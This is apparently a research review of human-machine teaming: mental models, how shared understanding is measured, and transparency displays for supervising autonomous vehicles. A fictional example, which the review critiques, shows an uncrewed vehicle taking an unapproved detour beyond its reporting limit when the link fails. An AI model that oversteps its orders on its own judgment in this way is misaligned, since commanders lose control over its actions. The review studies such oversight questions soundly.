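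Workload estimates are a third kind of model, and researchers disagree about what a machine should do with them. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, represent an operator's expertise, workload and trust as numbers that change over time. When workload passes a safety threshold, their model reduces the machine's authority and slows the flow of tasks. Barnes and colleagues describe the opposite response, in which the machine makes decisions without waiting for permission while workload is high, then returns them to the operator. Both responses have a rationale, because an overloaded operator can neither supervise a machine properly nor take on more work by hand.

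Maathuis and Cools describe autonomy as taking work off the operator, but their workload equation, as printed, subtracts a multiple of the share of work that the operator still does manually. Workload therefore falls fastest when the operator does everything.

An accurate workload estimate can also mislead, because a person with little to do is not necessarily paying attention. The Tempe operator had few driving tasks, so an estimate based on them would have rated her as free to take over, but she was streaming a television show. These failure modes come from reasoning and individual cases, and none of these papers measured how often they occur.

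### One changed order

Suppose that at 13:00 the underwater vehicle is surveying the northern half of a pipeline and has until 18:00 to cover all of it. The operator learns that bad weather will force the recovery ship to leave at 16:00 and that the client most wants pictures of one suspect joint in the south. The operator sends a new order: "Inspect the southern joint first. Reach the recovery point by 16:00."

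| Moment | The operator's model of the vehicle | The vehicle's model of the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Surveying the north; will go south later | Wants full coverage by 18:00 |
| Order sent but not received | Already heading south (wrong) | Still wants full coverage by 18:00 (out of date) |
| Order received | Heading south; will surface for a position fix on the way, as usual (wrong) | Wants the joint first; recovery by 16:00; speed matters more than an exact position (wrong) |
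| After the vehicle reports its plan and the operator corrects it | Heading south; will surface once for a fix; may miss small cracks in murky water | Wants the joint first, with an exact position; recovery by 16:00 |

Two disagreements arise here. One comes from the delay in the link, and a simple acknowledgement resolves it. Until the acknowledgement arrives, the operator should treat the order as sent but not yet in force.

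An acknowledgement would not expose the other disagreement, because the vehicle received every word correctly but inferred from the tighter deadline that it should skip the position fix. To reveal this, the vehicle has to report what it will now do differently: "Going south. Skipping position fix to save 15 minutes. Position error at the joint may reach 60 metres." The operator knows that a repair crew cannot use such an imprecise location, and tells the vehicle to take the fix. This resembles model reconciliation, a technique from planning research in which an explanation supplies the information that one model lacks.

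Soldiers call this kind of reply a back-brief. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) includes one in a fictional story about an uncrewed ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the vehicle to report if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. The vehicle must also send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the travel time. It replies with the mission, the route and the main constraints.

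Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message fails to get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves it partway through. In the story this is a success. But the outcome depended on whether the vehicle's representation of the commander's priorities was right, at the one moment when nobody could check it. A safer order would have said what to do if the link failed.

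### What the recent proposals demonstrate

In co-learning, people and machines adapt to each other and learn together over time. The best evidence comes from experiments with people, although these have mostly studied what the people learned.

van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams*, had participants work with a robot in a simulated earthquake zone, finding victims and bringing them to a command post. The researchers designed sequences of interaction to prompt learning, and compared them with no such help. The prompts improved participants' knowledge and their understanding of the robot, but the teams did not perform better. The researchers studied only the human's learning and describe this as a first step.

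*Design patterns for human-AI co-learning* (Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2022) had reported the same pattern in an earlier "Wizard of Oz" experiment, in which a person secretly plays some or all of the machine's part. Participants came to understand their partner better, but collaboration was no more fluent and performance was no higher. They tended to treat the robot as a tool and did not realise that the learning activities could help the team. In the 2025 study, participants interacted more with the robot and showed more commitment, yet performance still did not improve. This makes participants' view of the robot as a tool a less convincing explanation for the earlier result, though comparisons between separate studies are weak evidence.

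Training people when to use a machine has looked more promising. Lange, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* that players of a game worked more robustly with an AI partner if they had early guidance on how to use it than if they learned at their own pace. Teams with guided players also tended to score higher, and the AI helped most when the stakes were highest. But co-learning may not help everyone equally. Lu, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Do We Learn From Each Other* that AI feedback and workflow design can have unequal and potentially negative effects, depending on people's capacity for cognitive reflection, roughly the habit of questioning a first answer.

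Maathuis and Cools ran a simulation, without human participants, in which an operator and an AI adviser plan a cyberattack on an air-defence network in a coastal city and judge whether the harm to civilians would be proportionate. In their model, the AI's authority grows at a rate of 0.45 times trust, plus 0.35 times shared situation awareness, minus 0.25 times uncertainty in the environment. These three variables start at 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35 respectively, which gives a rate of 0.18. If shared awareness were zero, the rate would still be about 0.09. Trust can therefore substitute for shared understanding, even though the paper's policy is that authority may rise only as the two converge.

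In the simulation, trust eventually collapsed faster than the oversight mechanism could reduce the AI's authority. The planned attack counted as proportionate for only 44 percent of the hour. Maathuis and Cools cite the fall in authority under uncertainty, which military doctrine would expect, as evidence that the model is useful. But they wrote that behaviour into the equation, so the simulation can show what follows from their assumptions but not that real operators behave this way.

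Lindley and colleagues studied real work, but not in safety-critical settings. They observed the scientific team, interviewed and surveyed a machine learning research team, and documented their own use of AI agents. In all three cases, people had access to shared information and still lost track of why decisions had been made or which goals were current. They describe a cycle of building an understanding, acting on it, drifting apart and rebuilding it, but say their framework has not been tested prospectively. In a 2026 study they cite, by Gloaguen and others, files of background context made AI agents more expensive to run without generally making them more successful, so giving a machine more information about a team is evidently not enough to make it a better partner.

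### Tool or teammate?

In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) assume, without testing it, that machines "must act as effective teammates rather than mere tools". Shneiderman objects that the word "teammate" misleads people about what machines can do, and even some researchers who build such teams support this objection. Barnes and colleagues say it is a mistake to treat human teams as more than a metaphor for human-machine teams. A machine reasons within a formal model and with limited knowledge of the world, while people reason more broadly and flexibly but make errors even when they have the right information.

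Hepworth and colleagues give an example of how the metaphor could mislead. An autonomous supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its reward function gives too much weight to familiar data, but the soldiers decide that it has bonded with him. They will then expect it to stay with him under fire, when it may instead follow whichever beacon is most familiar.

Those who prefer "teammate" can reply that people who think of a machine as a tool may not bother to learn how it works or give it the information it needs. The rescue experiments give this some support, but they do not show that changing people's attitudes improves results. Soldiers also seem to care who is in charge. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy with machines that humans directed than with machines that directed humans.

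The requirements at the start of this section apply whether the machine is called a tool or a teammate, because they follow from interdependence, which a tool can have too. For example, Uber's car would have been safer if it had checked whether its operator was looking at the road. "Tool" seems the safer word for training operators, because it encourages fewer false expectations. For engineers, "teammate" is a useful reminder that the person is part of the system they are designing.

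### Can one-way understanding be enough?

A stronger objection is that the machine may not need a model of the person. If people understand the machine and keep it within fixed bounds, having it infer their goals or workload only adds another way to fail and makes it harder to predict and test.

Hepworth and colleagues appear to support this view. They want to replace "meaningful human control", in which a person supervises a system directly and can intervene, with "meaningful human command", in which a commander sets the purpose and limits and delegates the rest. They argue that mutual trust does not apply to machines, and that one-way trust within defined bounds may be enough if the vehicle is reliable and humans keep oversight.

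But even when trust runs only one way, understanding can run both ways. The vehicle in the story does not trust the commander, yet it stores the commander's purpose, priorities and limits and uses them to choose a detour. Hepworth and colleagues say that a machine needs a functional model of this kind, and that shared understanding requires transparency in both directions. They also concede that researchers have measured such understanding only in humans and that nobody has properly defined it for machines, so a commander who relies on it when delegating has no established way to test it.

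One-way understanding is probably enough when people can specify the machine's limits in advance, its orders are unlikely to change, and it can stop safely. Much underwater survey work meets these conditions, since a vehicle that cannot determine what to do next can often surface and wait. The vehicle carrying the wounded soldier cannot stop safely, because he could die while it waits.

A designer can give the machine a small model of the operator before attempting a rich one. It would hold the current order and when it was issued, who may change it, which priority takes precedence in a conflict, and what to do when nobody answers. An operator can read and correct each entry before launch, which is much harder with an inferred goal or a workload score.

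## How can a shared mental model be measured, and does it improve performance?

A commander who delegates a task to a machine would want to check beforehand that the two have compatible expectations. Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so researchers infer it from what people say or do. Norman distinguished a user's mental model of a system from the researcher's model of that mental model, and a study contains only the latter. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* notes that people are not fully reliable when they describe their own thinking, and that their behaviour depends on workload, stress and fatigue as well as on their mental model. Asking operators how trustworthy a system is may also make them more sceptical of it.

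### Ways of eliciting a model

In a relatedness-rating study, researchers choose the important concepts in a task and ask participants how closely each pair is related. Ten concepts make 45 pairs and 20 make 190, so the list has to be short. Software such as Pathfinder then converts the ratings into a network, dropping the direct link between two concepts when a chain of stronger links joins them. For example, if an operator rates time submerged as closely related to position error, and position error as closely related to surfacing, Pathfinder could drop a weaker link between time submerged and surfacing. The network shows which concepts a participant considers related, but not how, so an operator who thinks surfacing causes position error would produce the same link as one who knows surfacing corrects it.

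In concept mapping, participants arrange concepts themselves, for instance by putting "surface", "take position fix" and "resume transit" in order, so the researcher learns what they expect to happen first. In card sorting, participants group the concepts instead.

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) halts a simulation from time to time and asks the operator a few questions, such as where the vehicle is, why it surfaced, and what it will do next. The answers measure situation awareness, which is only indirect evidence of the operator's long-term mental model. Operators may answer correctly despite a poor model because they have just read the display, or incorrectly despite a good one because they were looking elsewhere.

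In a prediction test, researchers ask a person what the machine will do next and compare the answer with what it does. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* explains that most researchers agree expectations are the right thing to measure, because they should improve coordination and therefore performance.

Prediction scores need a baseline, however. Suppose the underwater vehicle surfaces in 4 of 20 test scenarios. Someone who always predicts that it will stay down is right 80 percent of the time. An operator who foresees three of the four surfacings and raises two false alarms scores 85 percent. The scores are close, but only the operator can tell an expected surfacing from a strange one. Researchers should report accuracy separately for scenarios where the vehicle surfaces and those where it stays down.

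### A network comparison, worked through

Suppose an operator's ratings of the concepts in a pipeline survey produce one network, and the vehicle's engineers draw a second for the vehicle from its planning rules. An experienced survey engineer supplies a third as the standard.

| Link | Operator | Vehicle | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time submerged – position error | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Position error – surfacing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
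| Surfacing – position fix | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No crack reported – pipe undamaged | Yes | Yes | No |
| Calm surface – weak current below | Yes | Yes | No |
| Murky water – missed cracks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Surfacing – radio contact | Yes | No | Yes |
| Silence – fault | Yes | No | No |
| Strong current – battery drain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time of day – current direction | No | Yes | No |
| Tide – current direction | No | No | Yes |

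The operator's network has 8 links, the vehicle's has 7, and they have 5 in common. A simple measure of similarity divides the common links by all the links that appear in either network:

5 / (8 + 7 − 5) = 0.5

The same formula measures accuracy when a network is compared with an expert's. Here the expert's network has 7 links. The operator's network shares 5 of them, so its accuracy is 5 / (8 + 7 − 5) = 0.5. The vehicle's network shares 4, so its accuracy is 4 / (7 + 7 − 4) = 0.4.

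Now suppose training teaches the operator to match the vehicle's model of the survey exactly. Similarity doubles to 1.0, but the operator's accuracy falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The operator no longer associates murky water with missed cracks, and both models still treat a pipe as undamaged if the vehicle has reported no crack.

The psychologist Nancy Cooke proposed several other measures for teams whose members do different jobs. Knowledge distribution is the share of the important information that at least one member has. Together, the operator and the vehicle had 6 of the expert's 7 links before the training and 4 after it. Other measures test members only on their own role, or only on their teammates' roles. Cooke found that teams often learn more about each other's roles over time, and that this was associated with better performance.

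### Why a machine's model is harder to elicit

The example relied on engineers who could read the vehicle's rules. In a system built on explicit logic, eliciting the model may be as simple as printing a variable. A deep learning system has no such list of concepts and links. Its knowledge is spread over a very large number of weights, and getting it to explain a prediction is a largely unsolved problem, according to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*. A language model could fill in the relatedness ratings, but its answers might have little to do with how it behaves on a mission.

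The review suggests asking the person and the machine direct, factual questions about the task and the team, or comparing how they use the controls. It reports that, as of 2022, no known study had collected measurements from both the human and the AI members of a team. It also notes that much of a machine's behaviour is fixed, so there is a correct set of expectations for the person to learn.

Prediction tests are useful because nobody has to inspect the machine's model. Engineers can run the vehicle through several hundred simulated situations, record what it does, and score operators on how well they predict it. However, operators who score well in these situations may not predict the vehicle's behavior as well in a new one.

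Researchers can run the same test in the other direction, to measure how well an agent models people. *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (2022) describes an agent that models people who exchange information with partners to answer a question. The paper says the model predicts both right and wrong answers with high accuracy, but gives its "true-negative accuracy" as 48 percent. If that is the share of wrong answers the model predicted, it missed about half of the cases in which a person most needs help.

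### What people expect an AI to be good at

A single accuracy score does not show an instructor what an operator has misunderstood. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, address this with item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its basic form, the number of questions a person gets right depends on *a* − *d*, ability minus difficulty. Kelly and colleagues use each participant's guesses about the AI's score to estimate how able the participant thinks the AI is and how hard they think each set of questions is for it.

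In the study, 203 online workers each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After every set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. The researchers assigned the partners at random and chose AI systems whose accuracy on each topic was close to that of the human partners. Two-thirds of the participants then saw the true scores.

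Participants without feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Feedback corrected much of this within four to six sets, but by the end participants still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people.

Participants also noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others. A statistical model with a separate perceived ability for each topic predicted their later guesses better than a model with one general ability. But they expected an AI's abilities to be much more strongly correlated across topics than a person's. When a weak AI partner did worse than they had expected, they lowered their estimates on all four topics, including maths and video games, where they had been underestimating it.

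An operator who made the same mistake might see the underwater vehicle miss a crack and start to doubt its navigation. An instructor could find out which ability the operator misjudges by using the method with navigation and crack detection in place of the trivia topics.

The partners were randomly assigned and closely matched, so the experiment is good evidence that describing a partner as an AI changes what people expect of it. It did not test whether better expectations improve teamwork, because participants never made a decision with their partner. The study dates from January 2023, and people's expectations of AI have probably changed since.

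### Evidence from human teams

Most of the evidence that shared mental models improve performance comes from teams of people. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 23 studies covering 1,511 teams and about 5,700 people. It included only studies that compared members' models with each other, which excluded work on accuracy alone. Teams with more similar models performed better, regardless of how researchers measured the models.

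The results for team process, which includes coordination, planning and backing each other up, depended on the method. Across 17 studies, the average correlation between shared models and team process was 0.22, corrected for measurement error. Shared models would therefore account for about 5 percent of the variation in team process.

| How researchers elicited the models | Studies | Teams | Corrected correlation with team process |
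|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness ratings | 6 | 271 | 0.27 |
| Concept maps or card sorting | 3 | 208 | 0.17 |
| Questionnaires or rating scales | 5 | 302 | −0.05 |

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus conclude that only methods that capture how knowledge is organised predict team process. This is plausible, since two people can agree with the same statements and still connect them differently. But results varied widely across the questionnaire studies, with an estimated 80 percent of the true correlations falling between −0.52 and 0.43. Some questionnaires may therefore work well even though the average correlation is near zero.

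The ranking of the other two methods is also less certain than the paper suggests. The paper reports that their confidence intervals do not overlap, but its interval for relatedness ratings has no width, because the analysis attributed all the variation between those six studies to chance. Conventional 90 percent intervals for the uncorrected correlations would overlap, running from about 0.14 to 0.33 for relatedness ratings (a correlation of 0.24 in 271 teams) and from about 0.05 to 0.27 for concept maps and card sorting.

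These are all correlations. In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, a companion analysis from the same year, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus describe the influence as running both ways, because working together also builds shared knowledge. The analysis covers 65 studies and 3,738 teams, and includes research on whether members know who knows what. It found a strong positive relationship between team cognition and performance. Part of that relationship remained after controlling for teams' behaviour and motivation, so shared knowledge is probably more than a by-product of motivation. But ability could still explain some of the relationship, since capable people may both learn a task faster and perform it better. Ability could also have affected the results of Lim and Klein's infantry study, because it measured soldiers' mental models and did not assign them.

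Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) aimed to replicate the companion analysis, which had found more than 50 terms for team cognition in the literature. A later meta-analysis, *Conditioning team cognition* (2023), found that team cognition matters most when a team has few other advantages, such as good leadership, structure or technology, that could compensate for a lack of it.

### Learning where a machine errs

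For someone who must accept or reject a machine's advice, the most valuable part of a mental model is knowing when the advice will be wrong. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues (2019) represent this knowledge as a function, *m*: *x* → {T, F}, which records whether the person trusts the AI to get each input *x* right. A perfect model would allow the best possible team performance, but users' models are imperfect because they learn them from a limited number of cases. Bansal and colleagues say the full version of their paper shows that even these imperfect models can greatly improve team performance.

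How well people can learn the function depends on the shape of the AI's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy*, another 2019 paper from Bansal's group, studied this experimentally. According to Kelly and colleagues' summary, people form a picture of an AI's overall behaviour, but a weaker one when its error boundary is more complex or more random. An operator can easily learn that a vehicle misses cracks in murky water. If it misses them only when the water is murky, the current is following and the battery is below half charge, the operator may never work out the pattern.

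*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, a 2021 paper on explainable AI, describes a user study in which researchers planted faults in AIs that controlled troops in a combat game. One AI stopped attacking whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood the fault knew when to switch the AI off. They could also keep using the AI by drawing enemies out of that corner with their own units.

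*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) says better mental models "led to" better teaming. But if this claim rests on comparing players who understood the fault with players who did not, stronger players may have been better at both understanding the fault and teaming. The paper also suggests that a simpler, less capable AI may make a better partner than a more capable one that is hard to predict.

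An update that makes an AI more accurate can make the team less accurate. Suppose a crack detector examines 50 images from clear water and 50 from murky water. The operator alone would classify 45 of 50 correctly in either kind of water. The operator has learned to accept the detector's answers for the clear images and to check the murky ones personally.

| | Clear: correct of 50 | Murky: correct of 50 | Total of 100 |
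|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector alone | 49 | 31 | 80 |
| Old detector, operator checks murky images | 49 | 45 | 94 |
| New detector alone | 44 | 48 | 92 |
| New detector, operator still checks murky images | 44 | 45 | 89 |
| New detector, operator checks clear images instead | 45 | 48 | 93 |

The new detector is 12 points more accurate, but the team's score drops 5 points because the detector's new mistakes fall where the operator no longer looks. Even after the operator adapts, the team does slightly worse than before the update. An update that improved only the murky images would have kept the team's score at 94 without retraining.

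This invented example illustrates the problem that Bansal and colleagues want developers to solve by making updates compatible with what users already expect. Another of their 2019 papers, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, treats updating as a tradeoff between performance and compatibility. In safety-critical work, it would be sensible to repeat operators' prediction tests after each update.

### Experiments with people and machines

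To show that understanding causes better performance, an experiment has to change what people understand, measure that change, and then measure their performance. Many studies don't measure what people understand. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* mentions one that treated shared displays as equivalent to shared task models without checking what participants had learned. The 2022 review concluded that no one had yet established a quantitative link between human-AI shared mental models and team performance.

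Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, came closer. Participants commanded a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to send a probe to the surface. They saw charts of a proposed trajectory, made an initial decision, learned what the AI recommended, and then made a final decision. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to see information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry first, and others to see only the charts. Each of the two experiments had 90 participants, who made ten decisions each.

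In the first experiment, the AI was always right. Participants who had the extra information agreed with it on 80 to 95 percent of their initial decisions, compared with 60 to 85 percent for participants without the information (p = 0.0001). The difference disappeared once participants saw the AI's recommendation, and final agreement was around 90 percent in every group.

In the second experiment, the AI was right only 60 percent of the time. The information made no significant difference to initial agreement, but it helped people reject bad advice (p = 0.0006). As people received more information and had to answer questions about it, their final agreement with wrong recommendations fell toward 40 percent, though the ideal was zero. The information also took more mental effort to use.

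Srivastava and colleagues used participants' agreement with the AI before its recommendation as a rough measure of shared situation awareness. This measure works only when the AI is always right. If the AI is right in six cases out of ten, a perfect participant agrees with it six times. But a participant who agrees with four wrong recommendations and two right ones also agrees six times, and makes only two correct decisions.

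Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the information caused them to reject more bad advice, but weaker evidence that it did so by improving their model of the AI. Knowing about a dust storm helps a person choose correctly even if they know nothing about the AI. The AI also failed in particular weather, so only the participants who received weather information could see the conditions in which it made mistakes.

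In the 2025 experiments, Lange and colleagues' early guidance seems to have helped teams, while van den Bosch and colleagues' learning prompts did not. One possible reason is that the guidance concerned the decision players had to make, whereas someone can learn many things about a rescue robot that are irrelevant to their next choice.

Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study of XSynth by Li and others. XSynth turns each person's mental model into a network and combines the networks into a shared picture. Ten design teams reported stronger shared mental models when they used it. However, this finding relies on the teams' own impressions and concerns understanding among people, with the AI as an aid.

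In a more decisive experiment, researchers would train a random half of the operators to predict the vehicle's behavior and give the others equal practice at something else. They would test everyone's predictions before the mission and then compare the two groups' performance, especially in situations where the display doesn't indicate what the vehicle will do next. If the trained operators predicted better but performed no better, the training might have covered the wrong predictions, or operators might be able to do the task well without predicting the vehicle's behavior.

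## What should the operator see while the system is acting?

An operator who cannot predict a vehicle's next move may still see it on a screen. The National Academies committee compared published lists of what such a screen should show. Together, the lists cover the system's mode, goals, plans and progress, the data it is using, its reasons, what it expects to happen, how confident it is, and how well it can handle the present situation. Each item is useful at some point in a mission, but an operator watching three vehicles cannot read every item for all three.

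### A screen for a vehicle that has changed route

Suppose the underwater vehicle is surveying a pipeline and has to reach its recovery point by 16:00. At 14:06 it turns off its planned route to avoid a strong current. The operator's screen could show six kinds of information about the change. The last column contains estimates, not measurements.

| Information | On the screen | Cost in attention |
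|---|---|---|
| State | 200 m east of pipeline at 14:06 | A glance, plus a look at the time if the link is slow |
| Intent | A dotted line on the map, back to the pipeline and then south | A glance at a map the operator is already using |
| Reason | "Strong current on planned route" | Reading a phrase and comparing it with what the operator knows |
| Forecast | "Recovery point at 15:40 (was 15:25)" | Checking against the deadline |
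| Confidence | "Arrival between 15:30 and 16:10" | Judging whether the late end of the range matters |
| Nearness to limits | "Position error 17 m; surfaces for a fix at 20 m" | Very little until the error approaches 20 m |

The forecast alone would reassure the operator, but the confidence line shows that the vehicle could miss its deadline. A sensible layout might always show the state, intent and limits, add the reason when the plan changes, and show the range only when a deadline falls inside it. The researchers who proposed the SAT model suggested that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, not the reasons. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, pointed out that nobody had tested this.

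Confidence is hard to show in one line because it depends on several kinds of uncertainty. The National Academies committee uses a model by Endsley and Jones that separates uncertainty about the data, what the data mean, what will happen next, and whether the chosen action will work. For example, the vehicle's sensor for water current might be faulty, or it might be accurate but detecting only a brief eddy. The current might be real but ease within minutes, or the detour might be slower than pushing through. An operator who sees only "70 percent confident" does not know which of these to check.

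Showing the operator how close the system is to its limits is harder still. The vehicle can show its position error because it calculates one, but if its crack detector fails in murky water without signaling a problem, the vehicle has no number to show. The committee wants particular attention paid to this problem. Engineers can partly fill the gap by using test results to decide when the screen should show a warning, such as "detector misses more cracks in this visibility" whenever the water is murky, but this works only for weaknesses they have already found.

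### How one extra detail can spoil a message

Two experiments with a planning agent called RoboLeader tested messages like the one about the current. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles through a simulated environment while doing several other tasks, and RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the reason and the time of the report behind it, such as "1 hour".

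*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that, in the first experiment, participants who saw the reason for RoboLeader's recommendations accepted fewer bad ones than participants who saw no reason. Participants who saw both the reason and the time did about as badly as those who saw no reason. Both of these groups reported more trust in RoboLeader than the group that saw only the reason.

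The age of a report can matter a great deal, as it would have in the Iranian school strike if the allegation about old data is right. But "1 hour" leaves a busy operator to work out whether the fog has cleared. "Fog reported an hour ago, may have cleared" would spare them that step, although the experiments did not test this wording.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both the original route and the alternative. RoboLeader's reasons helped little, and they seemed to worsen the performance of people whose questionnaire answers suggested a tendency towards complacency. A reason is probably most useful when it gives the operator information they cannot already see.

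### The Mercado experiment

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) is the most cited evidence for fuller displays. College students each acted as the operator of a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles defending a base. For each mission, a software agent proposed a preferred Plan A and a backup Plan B, and the participant chose between them by weighing the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities. Before each mission, participants received four intelligence messages, two of which were relevant.

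Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays, which followed the SAT levels. The first display showed only the agent's plan. The second added the agent's reasons in a text box and in a wheel-shaped chart, whose wedges varied in size and colour to show each factor. The third also showed what the agent was unsure of, using transparent wedges and vehicle icons, and statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

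Plan A, the agent's preferred plan, was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information such as the commander's intent. A participant who always accepted it would therefore have been right five times out of eight.

| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | Right decisions per eight missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 5.5 |
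| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 6.4 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 |

The National Academies committee quotes the paper's summary, which says that showing reasons raised correct use by 11 percent and correct rejection by 12 percent, and that adding uncertainty raised correct use by a further 2 percent and correct rejection by a further 14 percent. Bhaskara gives the rates for the two fuller displays, which show that these increases are in percentage points. The rates for the simplest display are calculated by subtracting the increases from showing reasons. The last column is the average of the correct use and correct rejection rates, weighted five to three because there were five right plans for every three wrong ones.

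Bhaskara also reports that the rise from 87 to 89 percent was not a real difference. So the uncertainty information helped participants reject bad plans without affecting how often they accepted good ones. This is encouraging, because if the information had merely made them suspicious, they would have rejected more good plans too. Even with the fullest display, participants still accepted about one bad plan in five.

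Participants took no longer to decide with the fuller displays, and neither their own ratings nor objective measures showed a heavier workload. They trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with the simplest, but their trust in its analysis of information did not change.

The conditions favoured transparency because the supporting information on the screen was always accurate, even though the agent's recommendations were often wrong. Participants had also received the intelligence that the agent had not taken into account, so seeing its reasons could show them what was missing. The Patriot crew did not have this advantage, since nobody had told them that the Tornado's IFF equipment was broken.

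Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a modified screen that separated forecasts from uncertainty. Performance was again best with the fullest display, and workload again did not rise, but this time participants took significantly longer to respond. Bhaskara noted that an early report, apparently of the same experiment, lacked the statistics needed to judge the differences in performance.

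### Do fuller displays help in general?

Wickens and colleagues (2022) reviewed 15 studies of automation transparency and, according to the National Academies committee, found significant support for it as a remedy for the out-of-the-loop problem. In this problem, people who leave a task to automation lose track of it and respond poorly when it fails. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and also found that transparency tended to be beneficial, though the results varied.

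Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis of ten studies, however, did not establish that transparency improves task performance on average. This does not refute Wickens and colleagues, who examined what happens when automation fails. A display could be worth having for those failures yet make little difference on the many occasions when the automation works. The result also does not rule out an average benefit, particularly because the ten studies used ten different screens.

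Individual trials also conflict. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants accepted or rejected advice about uncrewed vehicles, and a fuller display made them faster and more accurate and reduced their perceived workload. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), a fuller display did not make participants more accurate, but they checked the automation less often and stopped taking extra time over high-risk missions. The paper counts both changes as benefits. Making the same decisions with less effort is more efficient, but an operator who checks less would also be less likely to notice when the display is wrong.

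The benefit may depend on how attentive the viewer is. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), a fuller display improved accuracy for people who scored higher on a measure of attention, but not for those who scored lower. If this holds for trained operators, a designer who tests a screen only on the most attentive staff will overestimate how well it works.

It is also unclear why transparency helps when it does. The usual theory is that it improves the operator's mental model and situation awareness, which in turn improve decisions. Of the five research efforts in Bhaskara's review, only one measured situation awareness, and none directly tested whether participants' mental models had improved. Mercado's participants may have learned how the agent worked, or they may just have spotted an omission in each plan as it came up, a difference that would matter if the display failed.

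Another limitation is that student participants have no experience of the work. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) describes three studies that instead used licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. But a control room crew works under different conditions from one person supervising several vehicles over a poor link.

### Uncertainty and workload

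Uncertainty information helped in Mercado's experiment, but it made no difference to people supervising a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for a squad. Each participant used four displays while watching the surroundings for threats, and answered SAGAT-style questions about what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next. Adding forecasts to the display improved answers to the last two questions, but adding uncertainty did not improve them further. Oddly, participants understood the robot's reasons significantly better with forecasts than with the display that showed only its state and reasons, but no display led to significantly better understanding than the simplest one, which gave no reasons.

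The results may conflict because Mercado's participants had to choose a plan, and a warning that fog might slow a vehicle can change that choice. The mule's supervisors were only monitoring it, so a blurred edge around an icon gave them nothing to act on. But the two screens also presented uncertainty differently, and either difference could explain the conflict.

Endsley and Kiris found in 1994 that the way a system showed its confidence affected how long people took to decide. In a 1990 study by Selcon, people took longer to decide when the system's confidence was high.

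Designers who choose between screens by asking operators which they like could also easily pick the wrong one. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports that when designers added uncertainty information to another vehicle-management screen, usability seemed to fall while performance rose. The RoboLeader participants had trusted the agent most with the displays that worked worst for them.

Most of these experiments found no increase in workload from fuller displays, but there are exceptions. Kunze and colleagues (2019) found that showing uncertainty improved how well people took over from an automated system but also increased their workload. Helldin and colleagues (2014) found that people given information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty in a target classification task classified more targets correctly, but were slower and reported a higher workload.

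Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate demands such as mental effort and frustration after a task. Someone with capacity to spare may not notice the effort of reading another line of text, but the same line could be too much for an operator already dealing with an emergency. Finding no increase in workload in a calm laboratory is therefore weak evidence that the extra text won't overload operators in a control room.

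### Showing the situation before the advice

In Mars landing experiments by Srivastava and colleagues, seeing conditions such as dust storms before the AI's recommendation helped participants reject bad advice. The researchers argue that a person who starts from a recommendation has to work backwards to make sense of it. Designers can show conditions first with any AI, however opaque, because the information is about the world, not the software.

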